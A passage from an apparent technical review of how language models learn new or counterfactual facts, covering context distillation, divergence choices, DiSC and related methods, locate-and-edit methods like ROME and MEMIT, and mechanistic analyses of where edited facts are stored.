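Training Qwen3 on half the questions lowered its score only from 93.8% to 92.0% on FictBio and from 89.0% to 83.4% on MQuAKE-CF, so the student hadn't just memorized answers to questions that reappeared in the test. But the remaining questions probably still covered most of the same relations, and practice on those relations may have helped. One could rule this out by removing every training question about one relation, such as official languages, and then testing only that relation.

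The best evidence for propagation comes from the questions that need several new facts, because each training question was about only one. For example, to say who runs the city where the developer of Android has its headquarters, the student has to combine Google's move to New York with the city's new mayor. With Qwen3, multi-hop distillation scored 71.9% on these questions, and 99.0% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Halving the number of training questions lowered the score without written reasoning to 57.3%, so practice on single facts seems to help students combine them.

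### Facts that work in only one direction

Even here, the direction of the questions complicates the comparison with the controls. Four of the six questions of this type that the paper prints start from a newly introduced name, such as one about the country where Sebastian I is head of state. The direct questions all start from the country and ask for the name. Multi-hop training includes questions in both directions, so it may have helped by teaching the reverse of each fact. A student trained on direct questions placed Sebastian I in Spain instead of Britain.

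This kind of failure is well known in fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film. After fine-tuning on text that gave the name before the description, the model had to pick the right name when given the description. It scored near zero, while the model with the whole dataset in its prompt was nearly always right.

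The difference was smaller when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects from real relations, but replaced the words with nonsense so that the model couldn't know the facts from its original training. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts about gruds supported the same conclusion. The prompt still did better overall, but it was hardly better than fine-tuning when the only fact given in training about a category was its parent category. That case is rather like a new fact about an unfamiliar entity, since everything else has to be inferred from one statement.

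These results help explain plain fine-tuning's scores on Qwen3. It did well on ordinary FictBio questions, which require going from a country to its new leader. It did badly on questions that need several new facts, many of which require going from a new leader to the country.

### Letting the prompted model reason first

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning. They gave the model the training documents in its prompt, asked it to write rewordings, reversals and longer inferences, and added the results to the training data. The added text made explicit information that was already in the documents. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the celebrity reversals as the model with everything in its prompt, and it did better on many of the other tests.

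Gao and colleagues' questions work the same way. The prompted model draws the inferences during training, and the student learns the results. That may be enough for someone who wants a model to give correct answers. It is weaker evidence that the student can draw inferences by itself, especially since Lampinen and colleagues' instructions to the model included examples of reversals, one of the things they tested.

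Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found that the form of the added text matters. They wrote 75 invented but plausible news items and 375 questions about their consequences, and tested Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion weights. Models with at least 3 billion weights answered well with the news in the prompt and poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. Adding rewordings of the news helped little. Fine-tuning worked best on questions that the model wrote about the news and then answered with the news in its prompt. Park and colleagues call this a simplified form of context distillation, since they train on the written answers without matching probabilities.

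In mathematics and coding, larger models trained this way did nearly as well as models given the news in their prompt. One news item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and a test question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Practicing on similar questions with other numbers is less of a concern here, because a student that answers correctly for a pair it has never seen must have learned the rule. The method generally helped less in the other subjects, such as political events and sports records.

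Park and colleagues also found that a model learned almost nothing if the training text included the news before each question and answer. With the news in its prompt, the model already gives the right answer a high probability, so the loss is small and training changes little. The same should be true of the 10% of Gao and colleagues' examples that give the student the story. When they raised that share to 70%, Qwen3's score on questions that need several new facts fell from 71.9% to 56.2%, though its ordinary FictBio score fell only to 92.0%.

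They also found that in most training runs, the model at some point got worse at using the news when it was in the prompt, although longer training often reversed this. This may be a problem for Qi et al.'s distillation method. Its teacher, unlike one with fixed weights, changes with the student, so it could become a worse teacher as training goes on. Neither group tested whether this happens.

### When the student writes out its reasoning

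Written reasoning should make multi-hop questions easier, because the student can write down "Estonia" and then look up its president. These are Qwen3's percentages when it reasoned in writing:

| Method | FictBio | Several new facts | MQuAKE-CF | ReCoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.6 | 20.8 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.5 | 37.5 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Single-hop distillation, answers only | 92.0 | 84.4 | 41.8 | 62.5 |
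| Single-hop distillation, with reasoning | 44.4 | 45.8 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Multi-hop distillation, answers only | 94.4 | 99.0 | 43.6 | 73.6 |
| Multi-hop distillation, with reasoning | 89.8 | 58.3 | 83.0 | 78.1 |

AlphaEdit gained almost nothing, because written reasoning undid many of its edits. Even on direct FictBio questions, its score fell from 96.5% to 17.5%. In one example, the edited model correctly identified Estonia as Ilves's country and then named the real president, Alar Karis. The CHED benchmark had shown that MEMIT's edits often fail after text that mentions the old answer, and a model that reasons in writing about a country's leaders is likely to produce such text.

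For realistic facts, students did best when they trained on answers alone. Students trained on the teacher's reasoning sometimes repeated pieces of it where they didn't belong. When asked about the leader of the country that the band The Fireballs came from, one student identified the United States, but then mentioned the Dominican Republic and gave the Dominican president as its answer.

For false facts the order was reversed. The student that had learned only answers scored 89.0% on MQuAKE-CF when it answered immediately but 43.6% when it reasoned first, because it often recalled the new fact and then rejected it. In the *Naruto* example, it stated that the official language of Japan was Swedish, added that in reality it was Japanese, and answered Japanese. Training on the teacher's reasoning largely prevented this, and that student scored 83.0%. Llama's score fell only from 84.8% to 78.3%,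 perhaps because its reasoning is much shorter and left less room to reject the new fact.

The teacher's doubts can also pass to the student. When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare statements of the facts, the teacher followed them but wrote remarks such as "That's probably a fictional scenario". Students trained on this reasoning scored 0.7% on FictBio and 4.0% on MQuAKE-CF. Stories did not help in every case, although Gao and colleagues conclude that they always do. When Qwen3 trained on answers alone and answered immediately, bare statements gave 95.2% on FictBio, slightly more than stories did. Stories seem to help mainly by making the teacher's reasoning less sceptical.

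With exactly the right facts in its prompt, unedited Qwen3 scored 97.5% on FictBio, 99.0% on the questions that need several new facts and 93.5% on MQuAKE-CF. The best students came close on FictBio, matched it on the multi-fact questions and were about ten points behind on MQuAKE-CF. RippleCoT, a more realistic system that has to find the relevant facts for each question, scored 93.8%, 90.6% and 83.2%. It did about as well as the best student on FictBio and MQuAKE-CF, but its prompts averaged 775 tokens, compared with 32 for the student's.

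The students' reasoning can still read as if the story were in the prompt. One student, trained only on answers, referred to "the provided news" when explaining who led the British government, although its prompt contained just the question and instructions for answering it.

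## Distilling whole documents and facts the student cannot guess

With ROME, the person making an edit specifies the new answer, and the method searches for a vector that makes the model produce it. Distillation has no such target, and the student learns a fact only at positions in the training text where that fact makes the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's. If the fact is an arbitrary name that the student would never produce by itself, the training text may contain few such positions.

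*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses facts with invented names, such as "Sne's coach is Cour". When asked who Sne's coach is, a teacher with this sentence in its prompt should answer "Cour". The student, without the sentence, has no way to guess that name and might answer "John Smith".

### Who writes the training text

In off-policy distillation, the text comes from the teacher or another source, so the student can start learning to predict "Cour" at once. In on-policy distillation, the student writes "John Smith", and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position. The two models' probabilities differ sharply at the first word, so the student can learn something there. But once "John" is in the text, the teacher's predictions for the next word may contain little information about Cour.

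On-policy training is popular for other purposes because it gives the student practice at continuing from its own words, including its mistakes. A model has to do this in use, and a student that trains only on the teacher's text gets no practice at it.

The loss can also measure the divergence in either direction. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the two versions are

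$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\ln\frac{p}{q} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum q\ln\frac{q}{p}$$

The first is the forward divergence, which Padmanabhan and colleagues used, and the second is the reverse divergence. Researchers usually use the forward divergence with off-policy text and the reverse divergence with on-policy text.

The choice matters a lot for unlikely words. Suppose there are only three possible first words for the answer. The last two columns give the derivative of each loss with respect to a word's score. Training raises the score when the derivative is negative.

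| Next word | Teacher $p$ | Student $q$ | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cour | 0.98 | 0.000001 | −0.98 | −0.00002 |
| John | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Mary | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.39 | −0.10 |

The forward derivative is $q-p$, as in the *Dracula* example. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, derive the reverse one:

$$q\left(\ln\frac{q}{p}-D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right)$$

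This expression is multiplied by $q$, the student's own probability for the word, so it is close to zero for "Cour". The forward derivative is about 55,000 times as large. In this example, the reverse loss mainly moves probability from one wrong name to another. Both losses reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher, so training with the reverse loss could eventually reach that point, but it might take far too long.

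### Random codes

Cho and colleagues tested the two choices separately on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. The teacher's prompt contained 64 lines, each giving the code for one key. The codes were random strings, so the student could not guess them. The researchers varied code length from 2 to 128 characters and alphabet size from 2 to 62. They trained students for 400 steps with every combination of text source and divergence.

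The direction of the divergence mattered most. On the easiest codes among the main examples, both forward versions finished learning within 100 steps, while both reverse versions were still improving at step 400. A larger alphabet makes each character less likely under the student. With code length fixed, students trained with the forward loss still learned codes from larger alphabets, but those trained with the reverse loss failed more often as the alphabet grew. Giving the reverse-loss students the teacher's text made little difference.

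With the forward loss, on-policy students, which train on their own text, did badly once codes exceeded a few dozen tokens, whereas off-policy students, which train on the teacher's text, remained near perfect. Suppose the code is ABCD and an on-policy student writes X first. It then learns what the teacher would write after X, but not what should follow A, AB or ABC. It has to get the first character right before it can train on the second in the right context. With the teacher's text, it trains on all four characters in the same update.

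Cho and colleagues found that length mattered even between codes that were equally improbable as wholes under the untrained model. The on-policy student learned the 23-token codes but failed on the 64-token ones. When the researchers made the 64-token codes easier to guess, the student learned those too.

### Questions about scientific papers

Cho and colleagues then used real documents: 20 language-processing papers from the QASPER dataset and 20 biomedical articles from the BioASQ dataset. They trained a separate student on each document, using questions written by a large Qwen3 model and answers written by the teacher. The table gives average scores out of 100 on about 100 new questions per document. The QASPER score measures word overlap with the right answer. For BioASQ, the model lists up to five answers and gets full credit if the first is right, half credit if the first is wrong but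 the second is right, and so on.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | Qwen3 8B, QASPER | Qwen3 8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| On-policy, reverse loss | 39.0 | 32.4 | 30.2 | 27.6 |
| Off-policy, forward loss, fixed answers | 44.2 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the fixed answers | 48.5 | 44.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Off-policy, forward loss, new answers each step | 51.5 | 46.4 | 43.0 | 41.3 |
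| Adaptive-Policy Distillation | 55.8 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Document in the prompt | 76.4 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 71.3 |

The usual on-policy method did worse than off-policy distillation in all four settings. However, an experiment with Llama on BioASQ suggests that most of the deficit came from the reverse loss rather than from letting the student write its own training text. When the student still wrote the text but used the forward loss, its score rose from 32.4 to 45.0. That is higher than the score for off-policy distillation with fixed answers, and only 1.4 points below the version with new answers each step. Switching to the teacher's text while keeping the reverse loss did not help.

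Matching the teacher's probabilities helped on Qwen3 but not on Llama, where ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's fixed answers beat off-policy distillation on the same answers by more than 4 points.

### Using the teacher where the models disagree

Adaptive-Policy Distillation mixes the two approaches separately at each token. It first measures the forward divergence $\kappa$ between teacher and student, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

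$$g = 1-e^{-\kappa/\tau}$$

The method draws the next token from the teacher's probabilities with weight $g$ and from the student's with weight $1-g$, and it mixes the forward and reverse losses in the same proportions. The setting $\tau$ controls how much the two must disagree before the teacher has a large influence. At the first word of Sne's coach's name, the divergence $\kappa$ is about 13.4, so with $\tau=0.3$ the token almost always comes from the teacher and the loss is almost entirely forward. At a word where $\kappa$ is 0.03, $g$ is only about 0.1. As the student learns a fact, the divergence shrinks and training becomes more on-policy.

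With $\tau=10$, the teacher had only 2% to 3% of the weight in sampling, yet Llama's BioASQ score rose from 32.4 to 44.4. Giving the teacher 25% of the weight at every token produced about the same score, 44.5. With $\tau=0.3$, the teacher's average weight was almost the same, at 26%, but the score was 48.6, so it matters which tokens the teacher influences.

The method scored highest in every setting, but its lead over off-policy distillation with new answers was small in three settings and not statistically significant in one, even by the researchers' lenient standard. It achieved only 49% to 67% of the gain from putting the document in the prompt. On the few questions that people had written for the same QASPER papers, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher than the method with both models, though these differences may be due to chance.

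The training also reduced general ability. Llama averaged 51.7% on six general-ability tests before training, about 42% after Adaptive-Policy Distillation on a single document, and about 44% after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3 lost at most 3.3 points with any method.

### Longer invented answers

The invented names come from a controlled study in which Hao and colleagues tested the effect of answer length on Qwen3-4B. Every fact had the form "X's R is Y", where R was a relation such as coach. The subjects and answers were made-up words, each used only once in the dataset, so learning one fact did not help with another. The answers were exactly 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long, with eight facts of each length, and the researchers trained the model on all 32 facts together for 200 passes through the data.

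Off-policy distillation quickly taught answers of every length. With on-policy distillation, the 4-token answers began to improve first, then those of 8, 16 and 32 tokens, and the 32-token answers were still behind at the end. This would be expected if a student has to learn the beginning of an answer before it can practise the rest.

The scoring may exaggerate the delay, because an answer counted only if it matched exactly. If a student gets each token right 90% of the time, it produces 66% of 4-token answers correctly but only 3% of 32-token ones. Longer answers would therefore lag even if the student learned every position at the same rate. Measuring accuracy at each position, with the correct earlier tokens supplied, would separate this scoring effect from any real delay in learning. The study also compared one on-policy method with one off-policy method and, unlike Cho and colleagues,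 did not test the direction of the divergence separately.

Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the teacher had a hint drawn from a correct solution. On problems the student already solved in more than 60% of attempts, on-policy distillation did better than off-policy. On problems the student failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy distillation barely helped, while off-policy distillation produced a large improvement.

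But scores in mathematics can rise for reasons unrelated to the information in the teacher's prompt. In another experiment, on-policy distillation raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions by 17.5 points when the prompt only told the teacher to reason briefly, and by 10.6 points when the prompt contained the correct solution. The instruction made the teacher's predictions more certain, which may explain the gain. Invented names avoid this problem because a student cannot work out that Sne's coach is Cour just by reasoning better.

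### A teacher that has the answer

On-policy distillation can still teach new facts well. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters from 2025, after their Qwen2.5 model's training text ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. In their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, the student writes its own response to a question, while the teacher's prompt includes both the article and the correct answer.

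These percentages are for the 7-billion-weight model, which answered none of the questions before training. Strict accuracy requires every detail to be correct, while the lenient score accepts incomplete answers that contain no errors.

| Method | Strict | Lenient | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
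| Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The indirect questions depend on the new facts but don't mention them. One asks which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. The student scored 98% on these questions, so it could use what it had learned without being asked about it directly. This is some evidence of propagation, but an article about a large earthquake may well report that the country received aid. In that case the question tests whether the student can recall a fact it learned, more than whether it can infer a new one.

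Removing the correct answer from the teacher's prompt lowered strict accuracy from 89% to 75%, which is below ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher's failure to understand the article probably wasn't the main cause, since the untrained model scored 91% with the right article in its prompt. A teacher that also has the answer may give higher probabilities to the words the student needs, especially after the student has started to answer incorrectly. Unlike Cho and colleagues' method, however, this approach requires someone to supply correct answers.

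The student also copied the teacher's habits, sometimes beginning with "Based on the text" when its prompt contained no such text. Shenfeld and colleagues largely stopped this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. Training with their method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

These results are more consistent with those of Cho and colleagues than they first appear. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from the reverse divergence but report that the forward one worked best in practice, and Cho and colleagues found that switching from reverse to forward is enough to remove most of the on-policy deficit. The gradient formulas in Shenfeld and colleagues' paper are for the reverse version, so it isn't entirely clear which loss produced each result. The teachers also differed. Cho and colleagues kept the teacher's weights fixed and gave it only the document,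 while Shenfeld and colleagues gave it the answer and let its weights slowly follow the student's.

Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is essential, but they compared it with off-policy distillation only on tool use, where the model must choose the right software command. The untrained model already solved 42% of those tasks, so its own responses often contained the right behaviour. For the disasters, they compared their method with two kinds of fine-tuning. An off-policy student with the same teacher might have learned the new facts just as well, or better.

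### Using the document's own sentences

Both approaches require a model to write text before or during training. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* describes DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts), which avoids this by taking its transfer set from the document itself.

DiSC picks several sentences in each document, typically five, always including the last. For each one, the teacher processes the sentence with everything before it, while the student processes the sentence alone. If $s_i$ is the chosen sentence and $I$ the set of chosen positions, the loss is

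$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}D_{KL}\big(P_t[s_i\mid s_1\ldots s_{i-1}]\,\|\,P_s[s_i]\big)$$

where each term covers the predictions for all the tokens in the sentence. Suppose an article first reports that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome and later says "Visitors to the tower can also see the Colosseum." The earlier text makes "Colosseum" more probable for the teacher, and the student learns to expect it without that text. The method is off-policy, since neither model writes the sentence. It is also efficient, because each model can process all the chosen sentences in a single pass. For the student, DiSC joins them into one input and blocks attention between them.

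This design should work best when later sentences depend on earlier facts. If an article mentions an arbitrary name only once, the teacher may assign that name a high probability at few positions in the later sentences. A fact that appears only in the last sentence is never part of the teacher's extra context. A sentence may also begin with "She will take office in May", which doesn't identify "she" for the student. Padmanabhan and colleagues avoided that problem by counting only tokens after the entity's name, but DiSC has no such rule.

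The researchers tested DiSC on 5,000 invented news passages that contradict old facts, followed by 500 multiple-choice questions. They trained each model at several learning rates and chose the version that had learned most while losing no more than about five points on instruction following, mathematics or coding. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | Padmanabhan and colleagues' method | DiSC |
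|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.5 | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

Students trained with DiSC learned the most in every case but still missed more than half of the questions, which tested only whether they remembered the updates. DiSC also did best on biomedical documents under the same limit, though some of those gains were small. Llama's score, for example, rose from 79.3% to 81.7%, a difference of about five questions.

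The limit on losses required these versions to keep most of their other abilities. For Qwen2.5 7B, instruction following fell from 80.7% to 77.7% and mathematics from 49.9% to 44.3%. In a comparison of Llama versions chosen only for how much they had learned, DiSC taught more than fine-tuning and did less damage, though the damage was still considerable. The DiSC version answered 49.5% of the news questions, and its instruction following fell from 85.3% to 75.1%. The fine-tuned version answered 35.1%, and its instruction following fell to 68.1%.

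### The missing comparison with ROME

The invented-word study and the other three sets of experiments on new facts don't include ROME, MEMIT or any other locate-and-edit method, so the results can't show whether distillation teaches arbitrary names or documents better or worse than such methods.

The invented names would be particularly useful for comparing the methods, because ROME doesn't depend on the student guessing "Cour". But ROME has to produce the whole answer from a change at the end of the subject's name, which may be harder with 32 unfamiliar tokens than with one familiar city. Running ROME on Hao and colleagues' facts would show whether its success also depends on length. For whole documents, a fair test would be to give MEMIT the contents as triples and ask the edited model and the distilled student the same questions, including indirect ones.

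## Whether distilled facts are stored and retrieved like facts in a prompt

In context distillation, the teacher can use attention to copy "Rome" from its prompt, but the student has to get it from its weights. The two models therefore can't retrieve the fact in exactly the same way, though they might share the later steps.

Suppose the question is "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" In the teacher, attention at the word "Tower" can read the new city from the prompt and add it to the vector there. If the student's weights produce the same vector at "Tower", the later layers can process it in the same way in both models. But the teacher's attention at the end of the question can also read from the prompt directly. The student doesn't have the fact in its prompt, so it can only imitate the result.

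### Three hypotheses

Distillation might recreate the vectors that the prompt would have produced. If it does, the student should draw inferences it wasn't trained on about as well as its teacher, and make similar mistakes. Reversed questions are a harder test. If someone asks which iron tower stands in Rome, the teacher can attend from "Rome" in the question to "Rome" in its prompt and find the Eiffel Tower next to it. The student can do as well only if training has also changed its vector at "Rome", which a transfer set of sentences about the tower may not do. Two-hop questions pose a similar problem. If the question mentions only the restaurant Le Jules Verne, the teacher can first identify the building and then attend to its prompt in any later layer, so the student needs weights that supply "Rome" in those later layers too.

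Alternatively, distillation might store the fact as pretraining does, so that the tower's name leads to its new city just as the Louvre's name leads to Paris. Inferences the model wasn't trained on should then succeed about as often as they do for familiar old facts. Reversed questions should mostly fail unless the training text covers both directions. Two-hop questions should be difficult when the new fact comes second, because the model may identify the tower too late to look up its city, as Biran and colleagues found for old facts. Writing out the reasoning should help.

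The student might also store separate links between questions and answers. Training would connect the question about the tower's country to "Italy" and the question about its river to "Tiber", but nothing in the model would represent the tower as being in Rome.

| Questions | Recreated vectors | Storage as in pretraining | Separate links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained inferences | about as good as the teacher | about as good as for old facts | mostly fail |
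| Reversed | as good as the teacher only if the vectors match at every word | fail unless the training text covers both directions | fail unless trained |
| Two-hop, new fact second | close to the teacher if the weights act late enough | weaker, but better with written reasoning | fail unless trained |

A real student could combine all three. It might store the tower's city in one place and also have a direct link to "Italy", because that answer came up often in training.

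### What scores can reveal

A ripple-effect score counts correct answers, which different computations can produce. Suppose a teacher correctly answers eight of ten questions about the tower's move. A student with eight separate links would also score eight, as would a student that recreates the teacher's vectors. Even matching answers on every question don't distinguish the two hypotheses when the test questions resemble the transfer set. Gao and colleagues' best students nearly matched a prompted model on multi-hop questions, but their training had included very similar ones.

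Unequal scores can be more informative. If a student fails only on the relations missing from its transfer set, that suggests separate links. If the teacher answers reversed questions and the student doesn't, the student hasn't recreated all of the teacher's vectors, though it could still use either of the other kinds of storage.

Comparing names with descriptions would help to separate those two. The student might give the right city when a question names the tower but not when it mentions only the restaurant, even though the student can identify the building the restaurant is in. If old facts show the same drop, the new fact probably depends on the tower's name in the same way. If the student also answers untrained questions that name the tower, separate links become unlikely.

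Shared mistakes are weaker evidence than they seem because the teacher and student start with the same weights. Both may fail to name the Tiber because those weights don't store which river flows through Rome. An experimenter would first have to remove questions that depend on such missing facts.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that changing an MLP weight matrix can exactly reproduce the effect that text in the prompt has on one word of a question.

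Consider a block with an attention layer followed by an MLP, and ignore the running sum that carries vectors past both of them. Let $a$ be the output of attention at "Tower" when the prompt doesn't contain the new fact, and let $a+\delta$ be its output when it does. If $W$ is the MLP's first matrix, the fact changes the result from $Wa$ to $W(a+\delta)$. The same result follows without the fact if the matrix changes by

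$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^T}{\|a\|^2}$$

because $(W+\Delta W)a = Wa + W\delta$. This change has rank one. Dherin and colleagues prove that no smaller change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, produces an exact match. With the running sum included, the equivalence also requires a change to a vector that the block adds. They checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained to predict linear functions, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

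ROME's formula gives the same matrix if $C$ is the identity, the key is $a$ and the difference $r$ is $W\delta$. But ROME changes the MLP's second matrix instead of its first. It also finds its new value by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome", while in the formula above the prompt determines $\delta$.

The main difference from a stored edit is that $a$ and $\delta$ both depend on the question. The prompt may strongly affect the vector at "Tower" and hardly affect the one at "Louvre", so each word needs its own $\Delta W$. A case with two-number vectors shows the problem. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, let $a$ be $(1,0)$ for the tower, and suppose the prompt adds $(0,1)$. The formula gives

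$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the Louvre's vector is $(0.8,0.6)$ and the prompt should not change it. If the tower's change stays in the weights, it adds $(0,0.8)$ to the Louvre's vector. A different matrix, with rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,-1.33)$, gives the right result for both the tower and the Louvre. But it adds $(0,-1.33)$ to a third word with the vector $(0,1)$, which should also stay the same. No single matrix works for all three. Real vectors have many more dimensions, so one matrix can be right for more words, but there are also far more possible words and contexts.

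Dherin and colleagues therefore look for one fixed change that works approximately for many questions. If $a_k$ and $\delta_k$ belong to question $k$, they minimise

$$\sum_k \|\Delta a_k - W\delta_k\|^2$$

When the inverse exists, the solution is

$$\Delta = W\Big(\sum_k \delta_k a_k^T\Big)\Big(\sum_k a_k a_k^T\Big)^{-1}$$

This has the same form as MEMIT's update, except that MEMIT also includes ordinary keys to protect old facts. Each term in the first sum has rank one, but the total usually has a higher rank. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) likewise builds its best fixed matrix from a sum of rank-one changes, because a change that must be recalculated for every word is impractical to store permanently. Storing a prompt permanently therefore generally takes more than one rank-one edit.

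Dherin and colleagues tested the fixed change on a one-layer transformer by fitting it to between 1 and 100 questions. As the number of fitted questions grew, the results on 100 new questions approached those on the fitted ones. But the task was again to predict linear functions, which is much simpler than using a fact about a tower. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives a rank-one change and leaves models trained on language for future work.

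Context distillation also trains one set of weights to reproduce a prompt's effect on many inputs. However, its loss compares only the final probabilities, so a student can achieve a low loss without recreating the teacher's internal vectors.

Dherin and colleagues conclude that rank-one factual edits intervene on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its prompt. Their mathematics doesn't support such a strong claim. The result holds even for untrained weights and for networks without attention. It shows that a change to the weights could replace the prompt, but the model doesn't make that change, as they acknowledge.

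### Similar late layers after different edits

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked inside edited models. They compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. For each attention or MLP output $c$, they measured how much it raised the probability of an answer $y$:

$$C(y)=\log p(y\mid h+c)-\log p(y\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the model's running vector before $c$ is added. To get a probability from an intermediate vector, they applied the model's final conversion step early. They then subtracted the same measurement for the unedited model and averaged the results over about 50 successful edits for each method.

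The four methods produced similar patterns. Attention in the middle and late layers promoted the new answer most, while attention and MLPs in the middle layers together reduced support for the old one. MLPs hardly promoted the new answer in GPT-2 XL but helped somewhat in Llama 2. Cao and colleagues didn't test context distillation, so we don't know whether a distilled student would show the same pattern.

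Even for the methods they tested, the similarity is weak evidence of where the new answer came from, because all the measurements were at the last word of the prompt. After a ROME edit, attention has to carry the new signal from "Tower" to that word, while with in-context editing it can copy the answer from the added sentence. Attention would therefore promote "Rome" in both cases but get it from different places.

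Cao and colleagues call their method "purely observational" because it measures contributions without changing the model. Such measurements can mislead when two layers can each produce the same answer. Suppose one layer raises the probability of "Rome" from 1% to 90%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 99%. Their contributions are 4.5 and 0.1. But if the later layer can produce "Rome" by itself, removing the earlier one may barely change the answer. Testing this requires an intervention, such as causal tracing or the similar experiments that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, group under the name activation patching.

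Cao and colleagues intervened in unedited models by changing attention outputs to resemble those for the desired answer. In GPT-2 XL, doing this in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 98% of cases, compared with 18% in layers 0 to 25. Changing MLP outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced it in only 3%. This is causal evidence that attention outputs in those layers can control the answer, but it doesn't show that edited models produce their answers the same way.

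Methods with similar patterns in the late layers can also have very different ripple effects. On 120 popular edits from RippleEdits, Llama 2 scored 73% for subject aliasing after ROME edits and 5% with in-context editing. For relation specificity, the scores were 53% and 86%. Cohen and colleagues had measured over 93% on aliasing for in-context editing, so the low aliasing score here may come from the prompt format, which included 16 worked examples.

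### Facts that a model memorises but doesn't use

Causal evidence does exist for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained models on short questions about facts from biomedical and academic databases. In one example, the model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then tested it by asking which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo.

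The models remembered almost every fact but rarely combined two of them. The researchers then copied the vector at the first name in the question, "embryo" in this case, from one layer into another and let the model continue. They used the same model and the same question, so the copied vector brought in no outside information. These are the percentages of correct answers for the biomedical facts:

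| Model | Single facts | Two facts combined | Two facts, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and used the most effective ones. Some of the gain may also come from disturbing the model, since copying a vector from an unrelated fact raised the 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 12.4% to 19.4%. But the right vector did much better, so much of the missing information was already inside the model. Written reasoning, without any copying, reached 39.0%.

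Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores a new fact in early or late layers, while the model combines facts in the middle ones. Copying a vector into the middle layers worked best, whether it came from an earlier or a later layer. The success of copies from later layers fits Biran and colleagues' finding that the intermediate answer can appear too late. But lateness can't be the whole explanation, because copies from earlier layers also worked, which is more surprising since the vector skips part of its normal processing.

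The researchers also repeated the test during training. Before the model had memorised the facts, copying rarely helped. Afterwards, some copies produced the right answer, and copying worked at more layers as training continued. In successful cases, the model eventually answered without any copying. In failed cases, the number of layers where copying worked stopped growing. The researchers attribute this to the training loss, which is almost zero once the model answers the short questions correctly, so further training barely changes the weights.

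They tested this explanation by adding a loss that makes the middle-layer vector at the name resemble a later-layer vector from the same run:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\frac{\|h_i^{\text{mid}}-h_i^{\text{late}}\|^2}{\|h_i^{\text{late}}\|^2}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the name, and training treats the later vector as fixed. Accuracy on combined facts almost doubled on two Qwen2.5 models and rose by a relative 20% or so on two Llama 3.2 models. The researchers call this self-distillation. It differs from context distillation because the target comes from a later layer instead of a model with extra text in its prompt.

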